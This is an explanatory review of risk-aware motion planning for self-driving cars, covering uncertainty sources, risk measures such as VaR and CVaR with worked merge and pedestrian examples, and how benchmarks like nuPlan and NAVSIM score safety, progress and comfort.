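# Risk-aware planning under uncertainty in autonomous driving: how methods compare in safety, efficiency and smoothness

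## What does it mean for a self-driving car to plan with risk in mind?

Risk-aware planning is a family of methods for choosing a self-driving car's path and speed when the exact positions and next moves of other road users are uncertain. The software that makes this choice is called the planner, and the car it plans for is called the ego vehicle. Several times a second, the planner chooses a motion for the next few seconds. A risk-aware planner compares the candidate motions by how likely each one is to go wrong and how much harm would follow, and weighs this risk against progress along the route and the smoothness of the ride.

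Safety, efficiency and smoothness can conflict. A car that waits at a busy junction for a perfectly clear gap will hardly ever hit anything there, but it may sit for minutes with a queue behind it. If it takes the first plausible gap instead, it gets through quickly but occasionally forces another driver to brake hard. To find a sensible balance, engineers need a usable description of the car's uncertainty and a rule for weighing a small chance of great harm against a near-certain small loss.

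### From sensors to steering

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the conventional design as a chain of modules. Cameras, radar, satellite positioning and lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser light) provide sensor readings. A localisation module combines these readings with a map to estimate the car's position and heading. Perception detects and classifies the objects around the car and estimates their positions and speeds, and prediction forecasts where they will go over the next several seconds. The planner uses all of this to produce a trajectory, a path with a time attached to every point. Control then turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands.

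The chain forms a loop because the car's movement changes what its sensors pick up next. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) add in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that the modules run at different rates. In their drone example, object detection runs about 30 times a second, the planner 10 times and the flight controller 200 times, while the three-dimensional map updates only twice. The planner therefore works with some information that is older than the rest. A car driving through town at 15 metres per second would travel 7.5 metres between updates of such a map.

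Information about uncertainty can also be lost between modules. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) reports that most autonomous vehicles run without any representation of the uncertainty in a scene, even where a module's output is very uncertain. Suppose perception assigns a 60% probability to a blurred shape being a cyclist and 40% to its being a pedestrian. If only the label "cyclist" reaches the prediction module, it will forecast a cyclist's movement, and the planner will leave room for a cyclist. Risk-aware planning therefore depends on each module passing its probabilities to the next.

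Since about 2024 much of the industry has moved towards end-to-end driving, in which engineers train one system to turn sensor readings into a trajectory or control commands. Nebot and Berrio Perez put the turning point at version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which in 2024 replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single neural network. Some of the older division of labour remains. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes them as keeping a learned structure centred on the final plan, and Gammelli and colleagues hold that any autonomous robot still has to see, predict and decide, however its designers arrange the software.

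In an end-to-end system, it is harder to find where risk is weighed. One remedy is to draw many plans from the network and compare them. In *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Wintel, Høeg and colleagues (2025) drew 128 candidate trajectories from a single view of the scene in CARLA, a driving simulator. They added a rule that brakes the car when the candidates differ too much in speed. On one set of test routes, the rule raised the overall driving score by 1.7%. On another set with denser traffic, it cut collisions with other vehicles from 1.1 to 1.02 per kilometre, but the score did not improve because the car ran out of time more often.

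### Planning, then planning again

A trajectory for the next few seconds is out of date almost as soon as the planner has computed it. The standard answer is model predictive control (MPC): optimise a few seconds ahead, carry out the first step, then optimise again. In the form that Gammelli and colleagues give, the computer measures the current state x₀ (position, speed, heading) and looks for a sequence of inputs u₀, u₁, … (steering, acceleration) that minimises

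h(x_N) + Σ g(xₖ, uₖ), summed over the steps k = 0 to N − 1,

subject to a model of how the car moves, xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ), and to limits on every state and input. The stage cost g charges for things like deviation from the lane or harsh control at each step, and the terminal cost h stands in for everything after the last step. The car carries out only u₀. The rest of the sequence goes in the bin, the sensors supply a new state, and the optimisation starts afresh with its horizon, the stretch of time it covers, moved one step on. Throwing away most of each plan looks wasteful, but it is how new information gets in.

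Model predictive control (MPC) came out of the chemical industry in the 1970s, where processes were slow enough for the computers of the time. Current hardware solves MPC's optimisation problems tens or hundreds of times a second. The autonomous racing car in *Driving Context-guided Model Predictive Planning and Control for Autonomous Car Racing* (2026) runs MPC 100 times a second, with a horizon of 64 steps of 0.04 seconds, or about 2.6 seconds. The controller only follows a trajectory, and a separate planner decides on manoeuvres such as overtaking. Shah and colleagues tested predictions for city driving over horizons of 3 and 8 seconds.

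The length of the planning horizon affects safety. Gammelli and colleagues describe a car that approaches an obstacle fast and brakes too late because the obstacle lay beyond its horizon. By the time the optimiser can account for the obstacle, no safe solution is left. For example, a car that travels at 30 metres per second and brakes at 4.5 metres per second squared needs 100 metres to stop, but a plan that reaches 3 seconds ahead at constant speed covers only 90. Designers usually address this by requiring the last state of the plan to lie in a set where the car's behaviour is well understood, such as a set of states from which it can still stop.

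Moving obstacles produce a subtler version of the same failure. *RCSP* (Han and Zhu, 2026), a study of small mobile robots, describes a robot entering a doorway or corridor that is clear now but that somebody else is about to fill. When the robot decides to enter, nothing is too close and it is making good progress. Once inside, it can only brake, hesitate or collide. A planner that checks only current clearances misses this danger, because it exists only in some possible futures.

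### Where the uncertainty comes from

Some of the uncertainty concerns the ego vehicle itself. Wu and Campbell (2025), in *Semantic and Feature Guided Uncertainty Quantification of Visual Localization for Autonomous Vehicles*, studied cars that locate themselves by matching camera images, using recordings of sunny, night-time and snowy drives. In poor weather and light, the position errors no longer followed a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), and a mixture of several Gaussians predicted them better. Many planners assume a single Gaussian because it simplifies the algebra, so in snow they may misjudge how often the car is far from its estimated position.

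Sensors add errors about other road users. Measured distances are inexact, speed estimates lag, and a classifier can mistake a pushchair for a bicycle. Sensors also miss whatever is behind a lorry, a hedge or the corner of a building. A planner can account for such a hidden area by assuming that a road user might be anywhere it could physically have reached. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, use this assumption to build a guarantee against collision, and reduce the excess caution it causes by letting the planner count on what it will learn later, including from seeing nothing. Excess caution is a common complaint about such methods. Jia, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments*, divide earlier methods for hidden areas into those that overestimate risk, because they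 count every reachable position, and those that try to predict actual paths out of the hidden area but struggle to do so accurately.

Then there are other people's intentions, which no sensor measures. A driver at a junction may turn left or go straight on, and until the car starts to turn the two look alike. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of forecasting methods, describes a common way to represent this, the Gaussian mixture:

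p(x) = Σ πₖ N(x | μₖ, Σₖ)

Each component k represents one possible manoeuvre. Its weight πₖ is the probability of that manoeuvre, its mean μₖ is the most likely position, and its covariance Σₖ is the spread around that position. A planner needs the components separately because averaging "turns left" and "goes straight on" puts the car halfway between the two paths, where it will almost certainly not be.

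Researchers divide uncertainty into randomness in the world (aleatoric) and gaps in the model's knowledge (epistemic). In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction and Application in Planning for Autonomous Driving*, Shao, Xu and colleagues (2024) further divide the randomness by timescale. Over the next few moments, sensor noise and small variations in steering make a forecast less precise. Over a longer time, a driver may choose between manoeuvres, so the forecast has to cover several distinct paths. Epistemic uncertainty arises when a scene is rare or absent in the training data, and the model may then be wrong whatever probabilities it outputs.

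Shao and colleagues estimate the gaps with an ensemble: they train several copies of the same network from different random starting points, each on its own random resample of the data, and measure how much the copies disagree. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) writes the total covariance of a forecast as the sum of an aleatoric and an epistemic part. Suppose two copies each predict another car's position with a variance of 1 square metre, but one puts it 10 metres ahead and the other 14. The average variance within the copies (aleatoric) is 1 and the variance between their predictions (epistemic) is 4, so the planner should work with 5 instead of the 1 it would get from either copy alone.

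*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes the common textbook claim that more data will remove epistemic uncertainty. It constructs a case in which the training data contain no information about a hidden fact, however many samples there are, but a single observation from a different setting reveals it. In driving, a model will learn next to nothing about how people brake on ice from another million kilometres in dry weather, but it might learn a good deal from one winter somewhere cold. A large fleet alone is therefore weak evidence that a planner's knowledge has no gaps.

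### Putting a number on risk

Risk combines the probability of an outcome with its severity. Engineers assign each outcome a cost, a single number that covers collision damage, lost time, discomfort and anything else they want the car to avoid. A candidate trajectory has a spread of possible costs, one for each way the scene might unfold. To choose between two trajectories, the planner must reduce each spread to a single number, using a rule called a risk measure.

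In this example with invented numbers, a self-driving car needs to merge into a busy lane. The driver it would merge in front of will yield with probability 0.90, hesitate with probability 0.09, or accelerate to close the gap with probability 0.01. The car can merge now, edge forward and decide later, or wait. An annoying delay or forced braking carries a penalty of 10, and a collision carries a penalty of 100.

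| | Yields (0.90) | Hesitates (0.09) | Accelerates (0.01) | Expected cost | VaR at 0.95 | CVaR at 0.95 | CVaR at 0.99 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge now | 0 | 10 | 100 | **1.9** | 10 | 28 | 100 | 100 |
| Edge forward, decide later | 2 | 3 | 30 | 2.37 | **3** | **8.4** | 30 | 30 |
| Wait | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | **10** | **10** |

Expected cost is the average of the possible costs, weighted by their probabilities. For merging it is 0.9 × 0 + 0.09 × 10 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.9, the lowest of the three, so a planner that minimises expected cost merges. Over thousands of merges this keeps the total cost lowest, provided the individual costs are right. It also means accepting a collision in about one merge in a hundred because the other ninety-nine have such low costs.

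The worst case is the largest cost that can occur, however unlikely it is. It is 100 for merging, 30 for edging and 10 for waiting, so the car waits. It would still wait if the chance of the other driver accelerating were one in a billion. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) describes the average and the worst case as opposite extremes in the field. Averages can fail to reflect rare disasters, while worst-case assessments can be so cautious that the robot finds no workable plan. Measures that focus on the high-cost tail of the distribution fall between the two.

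Value at risk (VaR) marks where that tail begins. At level 0.95, it is the smallest cost that the outcome has at least a 0.95 probability of not exceeding. For merging this is 10, because the cost is 0 with probability 0.90 and at most 10 with probability 0.99. Limiting VaR amounts to a chance constraint, a cap on the probability of an unwanted event. The weakness of VaR is that it does not reflect how large the costs beyond it are. If the cost of the collision in the table rose from 100 to 100,000, the VaR of merging would stay at 10 at both the 0.95 and 0.99 levels.

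VaR can also be misleading when hazards combine. Suppose a car passes two side streets, and each independently carries a 4% chance of an incident with a cost of 100. At level 0.95, each street has a VaR of zero, since 4% is less than 5%. But the chance of at least one incident is 7.8%, so the VaR for both streets together is 100. This violates a property that Akella and colleagues call subadditivity, which requires that the risk of a sum not exceed the sum of the risks. Subadditivity is one of the four conditions for a coherent risk measure, and conditional value at risk meets all four.

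Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost within the tail, so at level 0.95 it is the average over the worst 5% of outcomes. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, developed a way to optimise it for financial portfolios and noted that the method would work outside finance too. The definition runs

CVaR = min over b of { b + E[max(cost − b, 0)] / (1 − level) }

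where E stands for the expected value and b is a trial threshold. For merging at level 0.95 the best threshold is b = 10. The cost exceeds it only in the collision, by 90, with probability 0.01, so CVaR is 10 + 0.9/0.05 = 28. For edging the best threshold is 3, and CVaR is 3 + 0.27/0.05 = 8.4. Waiting costs 10 whatever happens. Edging forward now comes out cheapest. At level 0.99 the tail is exactly the 1% in which the driver accelerates, the three figures become 100, 30 and 10, and the car waits.

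Many papers describe CVaR more loosely as the average of the costs beyond VaR. This is equivalent for smooth distributions, but it gives the wrong value with a handful of scenarios. Merging has a VaR of 10. The only cost strictly above that is 100, and the average of all costs at or above it is 19. The correct CVaR is 28, because the worst 5% consists of the 1% of collisions plus 4 of the 9 percentage points in which the driver hesitates. *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk*, a talk summary, says that CVaR "splits the atom" of probability at the threshold, and *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* develops the theory for such cases. These cases are common in planning because most planners represent the future by a finite set of scenarios.

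The figure of 28 can also be read as a worst-case expected cost. Akella and colleagues state a theorem that every coherent risk measure equals the worst expected cost over some set of alternative probability distributions. For CVaR at 0.95, the set contains every distribution in which no scenario is more than 20 times as likely as in the forecast. The worst of these raises the probability of "accelerates" from 1% to 20% and gives the other 80% to "hesitates", for an expected cost of 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10 = 28. The same CVaR formula can therefore express either dislike of bad outcomes or distrust of the forecast.

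### Which way the level runs

Papers define the level differently. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses a confidence level, so 0.95 refers to the worst 5% and a higher number is more cautious. Akella and colleagues, like Han and Zhu, use the size of the tail, so the worst 5% has level 0.05 and a lower number is more cautious.

Other papers apply CVaR to quantities for which low values are worse, so they average the lower tail. *When to Probe and When to Act* (2026) does this for a safety margin. If the margin has a Gaussian distribution, the tail average equals the mean minus the standard deviation times φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α, where α is the fraction of cases in the tail, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal distribution. With a mean of 2 metres and a standard deviation of half a metre, the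 average margin in the worst 5% of cases is about 0.97 metres. *RiSE-Drive* (2026) applies CVaR to the predicted scores of candidate plans.

"CVaR at 0.1" might mean the average over the worst 10% of outcomes or the average over the worst 90%, and the second is close to no caution. From here on, the level is the confidence level and CVaR is computed on a cost. Level 0.95 means the average cost over the worst 5% of outcomes, level 0 is the expected cost, and a higher level is more cautious.

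### Choosing the measure is a value judgement

In the merge example, each of the three actions came out best under some measure, even though the car's forecast and costs stayed the same. Under CVaR, merging is best up to a level of about 0.235, edging forward is best from there to about 0.961, and waiting is best above that. A team might regard a change from 0.95 to 0.97 as fine tuning, but at this junction it would make the car wait instead of edging forward.

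The costs work in the same way. If the designers set the cost of a collision at 150 instead of 100, the expected cost of merging rises from 1.9 to 2.4, and edging becomes the better choice even without a tail measure. The designers can't tell from the data whether a crash is 10 or 15 times as bad as an annoying delay.

The probabilities, by contrast, are matters of fact and can be wrong. If the driver accelerates in 2% of cases instead of 1%, and yields correspondingly less often, expected cost favours edging by 2.65 to 2.9. A planner with a poorly calibrated forecast, whose probabilities do not match how often things happen, will therefore choose badly under any measure that uses those probabilities.

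*Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) proposes that an uncertainty deserves attention if resolving it would lead to a better decision. The other driver's intention meets this test. If the car knew it in advance, it would merge when the driver yields (cost 0), edge when the driver hesitates (3) and wait when the driver accelerates (10), which would lower the expected cost from 1.9 to 0.37. Learning the make of the other car would not help, because the make changes none of the costs.

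The risk measure is only one part of a planner, and sometimes a minor one. Han and Zhu ran their robot through simulated bottlenecks with moving obstacles, 60 times for each variant of the planner. Two variants that scored commands by CVaR and then passed them through a local safety filter reached the goal every time. A variant with the same filter that scored commands by average risk failed once. When Han and Zhu kept CVaR but removed the filter, the robot collided in 47% of runs. In that setting, the filter mattered far more than the choice between tail risk and average risk, although a small robot in a corridor differs considerably from a car on a motorway.

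*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) makes the value judgement explicit. A rulebook is a list of rules ordered by priority, though some pairs have no ranking, and each rule measures how badly a trajectory breaks it. Wongpiromsarn gives every rule its own risk measure and tolerance, and only risk above the tolerance counts as a violation. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some rule of higher priority. Without the tolerance, the top rule would decide almost every comparison, and a tiny reduction in collision risk would justify any amount of delay.

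In the worked example, a car travels at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. One of them might step into the road, and this is more likely if the car slows down, because slowing looks like an invitation to cross. Severity is the impact speed squared, which is proportional to the energy of the collision. Avoiding pedestrians is the first priority, followed by staying in lane, then traffic flow and comfort, which are not ranked against each other.

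| Manoeuvre | Chance that a pedestrian steps out | Severity if so | Expected collision cost | Worst case | Other rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.001 | 225 | 0.225 | 225 | none |
| Slow gently | 0.01 | 175 | 1.75 | 175 | traffic flow |
| Brake to a stop | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 | traffic flow, comfort |
| Keep speed, move over 1 metre | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | lane keeping |

Compared with carrying on, slowing gently makes a collision less severe but ten times as likely. Its expected collision cost is therefore almost eight times as high, even though many people would call it the careful choice. Judged by the worst case, slowing gently is better, because the severity of a collision is 175 rather than 225.

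Stopping and moving over carry no collision risk under any measure, but neither is always best because each breaks a lower-priority rule. Keeping speed is the best choice with VaR at a level of 0.999 or below and no tolerance for risk above zero. That setting accepts a collision probability of up to one in a thousand. At a stricter level, the car should stop or move over, depending on whether the designers tolerate a metre's deviation from the lane. Slowing gently is best only under a narrow set of choices, such as the worst case combined with a tolerance of at least 175 and less than 225. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no trajectory is "universally best".

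The example uses illustrative probabilities and assumes that the other side of the road is empty. In the real incident behind it, in Romania, a person fell into the path of a Tesla, which steered around them, crossed into oncoming traffic and hit another car. The zero cost assigned to moving over is therefore only as reliable as the list of scenarios used to calculate it. The formalism does provide a record of the reasons for choosing a trajectory. Whenever an alternative does better than the chosen trajectory on one rule, there must be another rule, not lower in priority, on which it can do worse. A regulator could write the rules and their order, and a manufacturer would then have to state the risk measure and the tolerance for each. They could not simply copy public preferences, because an earlier study of preference data, which Wongpiromsarn cites, found that people disagree about the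 best way to drive.

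## How are safety, efficiency and smoothness measured?

Researchers compare planners by running them through many short traffic scenes, mostly in simulation, and recording how the ego vehicle moves relative to the road and other road users. The results depend on how the simulated traffic behaves and how the researchers score the recorded movement. As with risk measures, some of these choices are value judgements.

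### Types of test

In an open-loop test, the planner receives a recording of a human driver's trip and proposes a trajectory, but the car still follows the recorded path. Researchers then compare the two paths, often using average displacement error, the mean distance between the planned and recorded positions. This measures how closely the plan matches what one driver did on one occasion. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced the benchmark of the same name, argues that displacement error penalises a safe trajectory just for differing from the recording.

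In a closed-loop test, the car follows the planner's trajectory, so each decision changes the situation for the next one. A small steering error can grow over several seconds, and the planner has to recover from it.

In log replay, the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle does, while in reactive traffic they respond to it. If the ego vehicle stops at a junction where the recorded driver went straight through, the vehicle behind may drive into it without braking in log replay, whereas a reactive vehicle would slow down. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for simulated traffic, notes that the problem grows during a run as the ego vehicle moves further from the recorded path.

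Reactive vehicles often follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap ahead and how fast that gap is closing. Even when the surrounding vehicles react, a simulation may replay the recorded movements of other road users, as *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) does for pedestrians.

The documentation of nuPlan (2023), a planning benchmark built from about 1,300 hours of recorded driving, describes three modes: open-loop, closed-loop with log replay, and closed-loop with reactive traffic. Each scenario lasts up to 15 seconds, in 0.1-second steps.

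### Safety

The collision rate is either the share of runs in which the car hits something or the number of collisions per kilometre. A 15-second run at 10 metres per second covers 150 metres, so one collision in 100 such runs is one every 15 kilometres. Human drivers collide far less often than that, but benchmark designers pick difficult scenes on purpose.

The at-fault collision rate leaves out crashes that the planner could not reasonably have prevented. *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) gives nuPlan's rules. The ego vehicle is at fault if it hits something stationary, if its front hits a moving road user, or if its side hits one while the ego vehicle is in an intersection or across more than one lane. Log replay requires a rule of this kind because replayed vehicles never brake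 for the ego vehicle. However, the rule also means that if a planner brakes hard for no reason and causes a rear-end crash, the crash is not counted. *NAVSIM*, which uses the same logic, acknowledges that it gives little importance to the scene behind the ego vehicle.

Simulations built from a car's recordings can overcount or undercount collisions. Dauner and colleagues describe objects that appear abruptly in front of the ego vehicle because the recording car had not seen them earlier. Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Shift & Drift*, explain that a road user the recording car never saw is missing from the simulation, so the ego vehicle can drive through that person's position without registering a collision. They built their own test from drone footage to avoid this.

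Since collisions are rare, researchers also measure near misses. One measure is minimum distance, the smallest gap between the ego vehicle and any other vehicle or person during a run. It doesn't account for speed, so passing half a metre from a cyclist at 15 metres per second scores the same as passing half a metre from a parked car at walking pace, though the first is more dangerous.

Time to collision (TTC) is the time until two road users would hit each other if both kept their present motion. For one car behind another, it is the gap divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, so a 20-metre gap closing at 5 metres per second gives 4 seconds. Where paths cross at an angle, the simulator projects both road users forward and calculates when they would first overlap. The usual figure for a run is its lowest TTC.

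TTC is infinite when the gap between two cars is not closing, however small the gap is. Two cars 5 metres apart on a motorway, both travelling at 30 metres per second, therefore pass any TTC test. If the leader braked at 4.5 metres per second squared and the follower braked equally hard one second later, they would collide about 1.6 seconds after the leader began to brake.

Benchmark thresholds for time to collision (TTC) are also low. nuPlan fails a run only if TTC falls to 0.95 seconds or less. *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) gives NAVSIM's limit as 0.9 seconds. At a closing speed of 5 metres per second, a car could come within 5 metres and still pass both.

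Post-encroachment time applies where paths cross. It is the time between one road user leaving the shared patch of road and the other entering it. If a cyclist clears the crossing point 6.0 seconds into a run and the car arrives at 7.2 seconds, the post-encroachment time is 1.2 seconds. It is calculated from what happened, so it doesn't assume constant speed. It can disagree with TTC. For example, a car that drives fast towards the cyclist and brakes at the last moment may have a very low TTC but a long post-encroachment time.

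### Efficiency

Progress is how far the car gets along its route, usually relative to a reference. In nuPlan, the reference is the human driver in the same scene. If the human covered 120 metres and the planner covers 90, progress is 0.75. The ratio is capped at 1. Dauner and colleagues (2023) point out that the human drivers often exceeded the speed limit, so a planner that obeys it can practically never get a full score.

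NAVSIM measures progress against an estimate of how far the car could safely have gone. The estimate comes from PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that tries several speeds and positions in the lane. The recorded human drivers average 87.5% on this scale, so a progress score of 0.9 in NAVSIM is not equivalent to 0.9 in nuPlan.

Travel time is the time from start to destination, and average speed is the distance covered divided by the time taken. The success rate is the share of runs in which the car reaches its destination within the time limit and without a disqualifying event such as a crash. Studies differ on which events disqualify a run. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) describes Bench2Drive, a benchmark with 220 routes in the CARLA simulator that reports a driving score, success rate, efficiency and comfort separately.

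### Smoothness

Passengers feel acceleration as a push and jerk as a change in that push. Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort by Construction*, compute both from the car's simulated motion in steps of Δt = 0.1 seconds:

longitudinal acceleration = change in speed / Δt

lateral acceleration = speed × yaw rate

jerk = change in acceleration / Δt

The yaw rate is how fast the car's heading turns. Researchers summarise each quantity over a run by its peak or by its root mean square (RMS), the square root of the average of the squared values:

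RMS = √((a₁² + a₂² + … + a_N²) / N)

RMS acceleration measures how much the car pushes its passengers about over the whole run, while peak acceleration measures the strongest push. A car that brakes steadily at 1 metre per second squared for ten seconds has an RMS of 1 and a peak of 1. If it instead drives at constant speed for nine seconds and then brakes at 3.16 metres per second squared for one second, its RMS is still 1 but its peak is 3.16.

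nuPlan sets a limit on the peak of six quantities, and a run passes its comfort test only if every one stays within its limit throughout. Autoware's *EPDMS Metrics*, the documentation of an open-source driving system that has adopted these tests, lists the limits.

| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Longitudinal acceleration | −4.05 to 2.40 m/s² |
| Lateral acceleration | 4.89 m/s² in either direction |
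| Jerk, overall | 8.37 m/s³ |
| Longitudinal jerk | 4.13 m/s³ |
| Yaw rate | 0.95 rad/s (about 54 degrees per second) |
| Yaw acceleration | 1.93 rad/s² (about 111 degrees per second squared) |

At 10 metres per second, the tightest bend the lateral acceleration limit allows has a radius of about 20 metres. The yaw-rate limit matters only below about 5 metres per second, because above that speed the car reaches the lateral acceleration limit first. Under the longitudinal jerk limit, the car must take nearly a second to go from no braking to braking at 4 metres per second squared.

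According to the NAVSIM supplement, nuPlan's developers derived the limits from human driving, so the limits roughly reflect how people drive, which is much less smooth than passengers like. *Toward a Holistic Multi-Criteria Trajectory Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets the jerk limit for a comfortable ride at 0.9 metres per second cubed, less than a quarter of nuPlan's longitudinal limit. At that rate the same build-up of braking would take about 4.4 seconds, too long for an emergency. Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe three graded profiles from earlier research, each based on a different standard. The strictest keeps standing bus passengers from losing their balance, the middle one suits people in car seats, and the loosest follows the extremes of observed human driving.

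Smoothness also affects how far a low collision rate can be trusted as evidence of safety. Rothenhäusler and colleagues found that planners trained by trial and error in common simulators avoid collisions through sharp last-second braking and steering that no passenger would accept. These simulators allow a car to go from full braking to full throttle within a tenth of a second. A change from −4 to +2 metres per second squared in that time is a jerk of 60 metres per second cubed, more than fourteen times nuPlan's longitudinal limit. The low collision rates of such planners therefore depend partly on simulators allowing unrealistically harsh manoeuvres.

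### Combining the measurements into one score

To rank planners, a benchmark needs a single number for each. *NAVSIM* computes one for every scene and averages over scenes:

score = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 5 × EP + 2 × C) / 12

NC stands for no at-fault collision and DAC for drivable area compliance, which is 0 if any corner of the car leaves the road and 1 otherwise. The time-to-collision (TTC) and comfort (C) terms are 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and ego progress (EP) runs from 0 to 1. The planner receives each scene once, and the simulated car then follows the whole four-second plan among replayed traffic, so the test falls between open-loop and closed-loop.

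A safe, smooth plan with half the possible progress scores (5 + 2.5 + 2)/12 = 0.79. A safe but rough plan with full progress scores 10/12 = 0.83. A smooth plan with full progress that fails the TTC check scores 7/12 = 0.58. An at-fault crash with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist reduces the score to 0, however good the rest of the plan is. One such collision with a traffic cone or other static object halves the score, and a second reduces it to 0.

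Under these weights, failing the comfort test lowers the score as much as losing 40% of the progress, so a smooth plan with 60% progress ties with a rough one with full progress. Failing the TTC check lowers the score as much as not moving at all. A car that stands still safely and smoothly therefore gets the same 0.58 as one that drives the full distance with a near miss.

NAVSIM took its weights from PDM-Closed and the 2023 nuPlan competition. It describes them as robust because the top three entries in its 2024 competition would have kept their places if all three terms had been weighted equally. Equal weights do change the order of plans as different as the ones above, giving the smooth plan with half the progress 0.83 and the rough one 0.67.

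nuPlan's own closed-loop score has the same structure, with some differences. It adds compliance with the speed limit, at a weight of 4, and a multiplier for driving in the right direction. A further multiplier sets the score to 0 if the car covers less than 20% of the human's distance, so standing still earns nothing.

Cao and colleagues introduced version 2 of NAVSIM, with a longer formula:

score = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × LK + 2 × HC + 2 × EC) / 16

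Under the driving direction compliance (DDC) thresholds in *CodeWAM* (2026), travelling 2 metres or more in an oncoming lane within one second halves the score, and 6 metres or more reduces it to 0, except at intersections. Traffic light compliance (TLC) is 0 if the car runs a red light. Lane keeping (LK) fails if the car stays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for 2 seconds, except at intersections.

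The single comfort term has become two, history comfort (HC) and extended comfort (EC). HC applies nuPlan's limits to the plan joined to the car's recorded past motion, so it also counts a jolt at the moment the plan begins. EC compares the plans made at two neighbouring moments. Autoware's documentation gives limits for the RMS difference between them where they overlap in time: 0.7 for acceleration, 0.5 for jerk, and 0.1 each for yaw rate and yaw acceleration. A planner whose plans change too much from one moment to the next fails EC, even if each plan is smooth on its own.

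The table shows each plan's score under each formula, assuming that no plan breaks any other rule and that the rough plan fails both comfort terms of version 2.

| Plan | NAVSIM version 1 | Version 1, equal weights | nuPlan | NAVSIM version 2, first stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and smooth, half the progress | 0.79 | **0.83** | 0.84 | **0.84** |
| Safe but rough, full progress | **0.83** | 0.67 | **0.88** | 0.75 |
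| Smooth, full progress, TTC failed | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Safe and smooth, no progress | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.69 |
| At-fault crash with a road user | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fast, rough plan scores higher than the slow, smooth one on nuPlan and version 1 of NAVSIM, but lower on version 2 of NAVSIM. A ranking that combines safety, progress and comfort therefore depends partly on the benchmark designers' preferences.

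Version 2 also ignores most violations that the human driver committed in the same scene, such as briefly crossing into the opposite lane to pass an obstacle. This avoids penalising a planner for sensible driving or for errors in the map or labels. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may also hide real failures, since human driving is not always safe.

The other change is a second stage, which begins after the first four seconds. The planner receives artificial camera views from positions near the point the human driver had reached by then, some of them up to 2 metres to either side. It makes a new plan from each view, and the scores from the views closest to where its own first plan ended get the most weight. The final score is the first-stage score multiplied by the weighted average from the second stage, so 0.84 followed by 0.70 gives 0.59.

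The second stage tests recovery from small errors with about 13 planner calls per scene, compared with 80 for a closed-loop run. Across 83 planners, the two-stage score had a correlation of 0.89 with nuPlan's closed-loop score, compared with 0.83 for a single-stage score. The comparison left out traffic lights, lane keeping and extended comfort, which nuPlan's closed-loop test does not support. It also used only another simulator as the reference, so it does not show how well the score matches driving on real roads.

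Some papers report a version 2 score without running both stages. *CodeWAM*, for example, gives single-stage results on version 1's test scenes with replayed traffic. Cao and colleagues discourage this practice, and these scores can't be compared with those on the official leaderboard.

### What averages and pass marks leave out

A planner can average a composite score of 0.79 by driving every scene safely at half the possible progress, or by driving 79% of scenes perfectly and crashing in the other 21%. Only the score's separate terms distinguish these cases, so papers should always report the collision rate alongside a composite score.

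Averages over only the successful runs favor planners that fail the hard cases. In an invented example, planners A and B each attempt 80 easy routes and 20 hard ones. A finishes every route, taking 30 seconds on each easy one and 60 on each hard one, so it averages 36 seconds. B takes 32 seconds on each easy route and never finishes a hard one, so its average over successful runs is 32 seconds. B therefore looks 4 seconds faster than A, even though it was slower on every route it completed.

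One simple remedy is to compare only the routes that both planners finished, which gives 30 seconds for A and 32 for B. Another is to count a failed run as the full time limit, which raises B's average to 49.6 seconds if the limit is 120. The same bias affects comfort and minimum distance, since a run that ends in a crash is usually neither smooth nor well clear of other traffic.

Pass-or-fail comfort terms don't measure how rough a ride is. Under nuPlan's limits, peak longitudinal jerks of 0.5 and 4.0 metres per second cubed both pass, while 4.2 and 40 both fail. In *NAVSIM*'s main comparison, all six planners passed the comfort test in at least 99.8% of scenes. One of them only held its speed and heading, which is comfortable but can take the car off the road.

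Extended comfort separates planners much better than history comfort does. On version 2's leaderboard in March 2026, first-stage pass rates for extended comfort ranged from 28% to 79% across eleven planners, while all but one of them passed history comfort in more than 95% of scenes. Both terms give only a pass or a fail, so peak and RMS values still show better how two rides differ.

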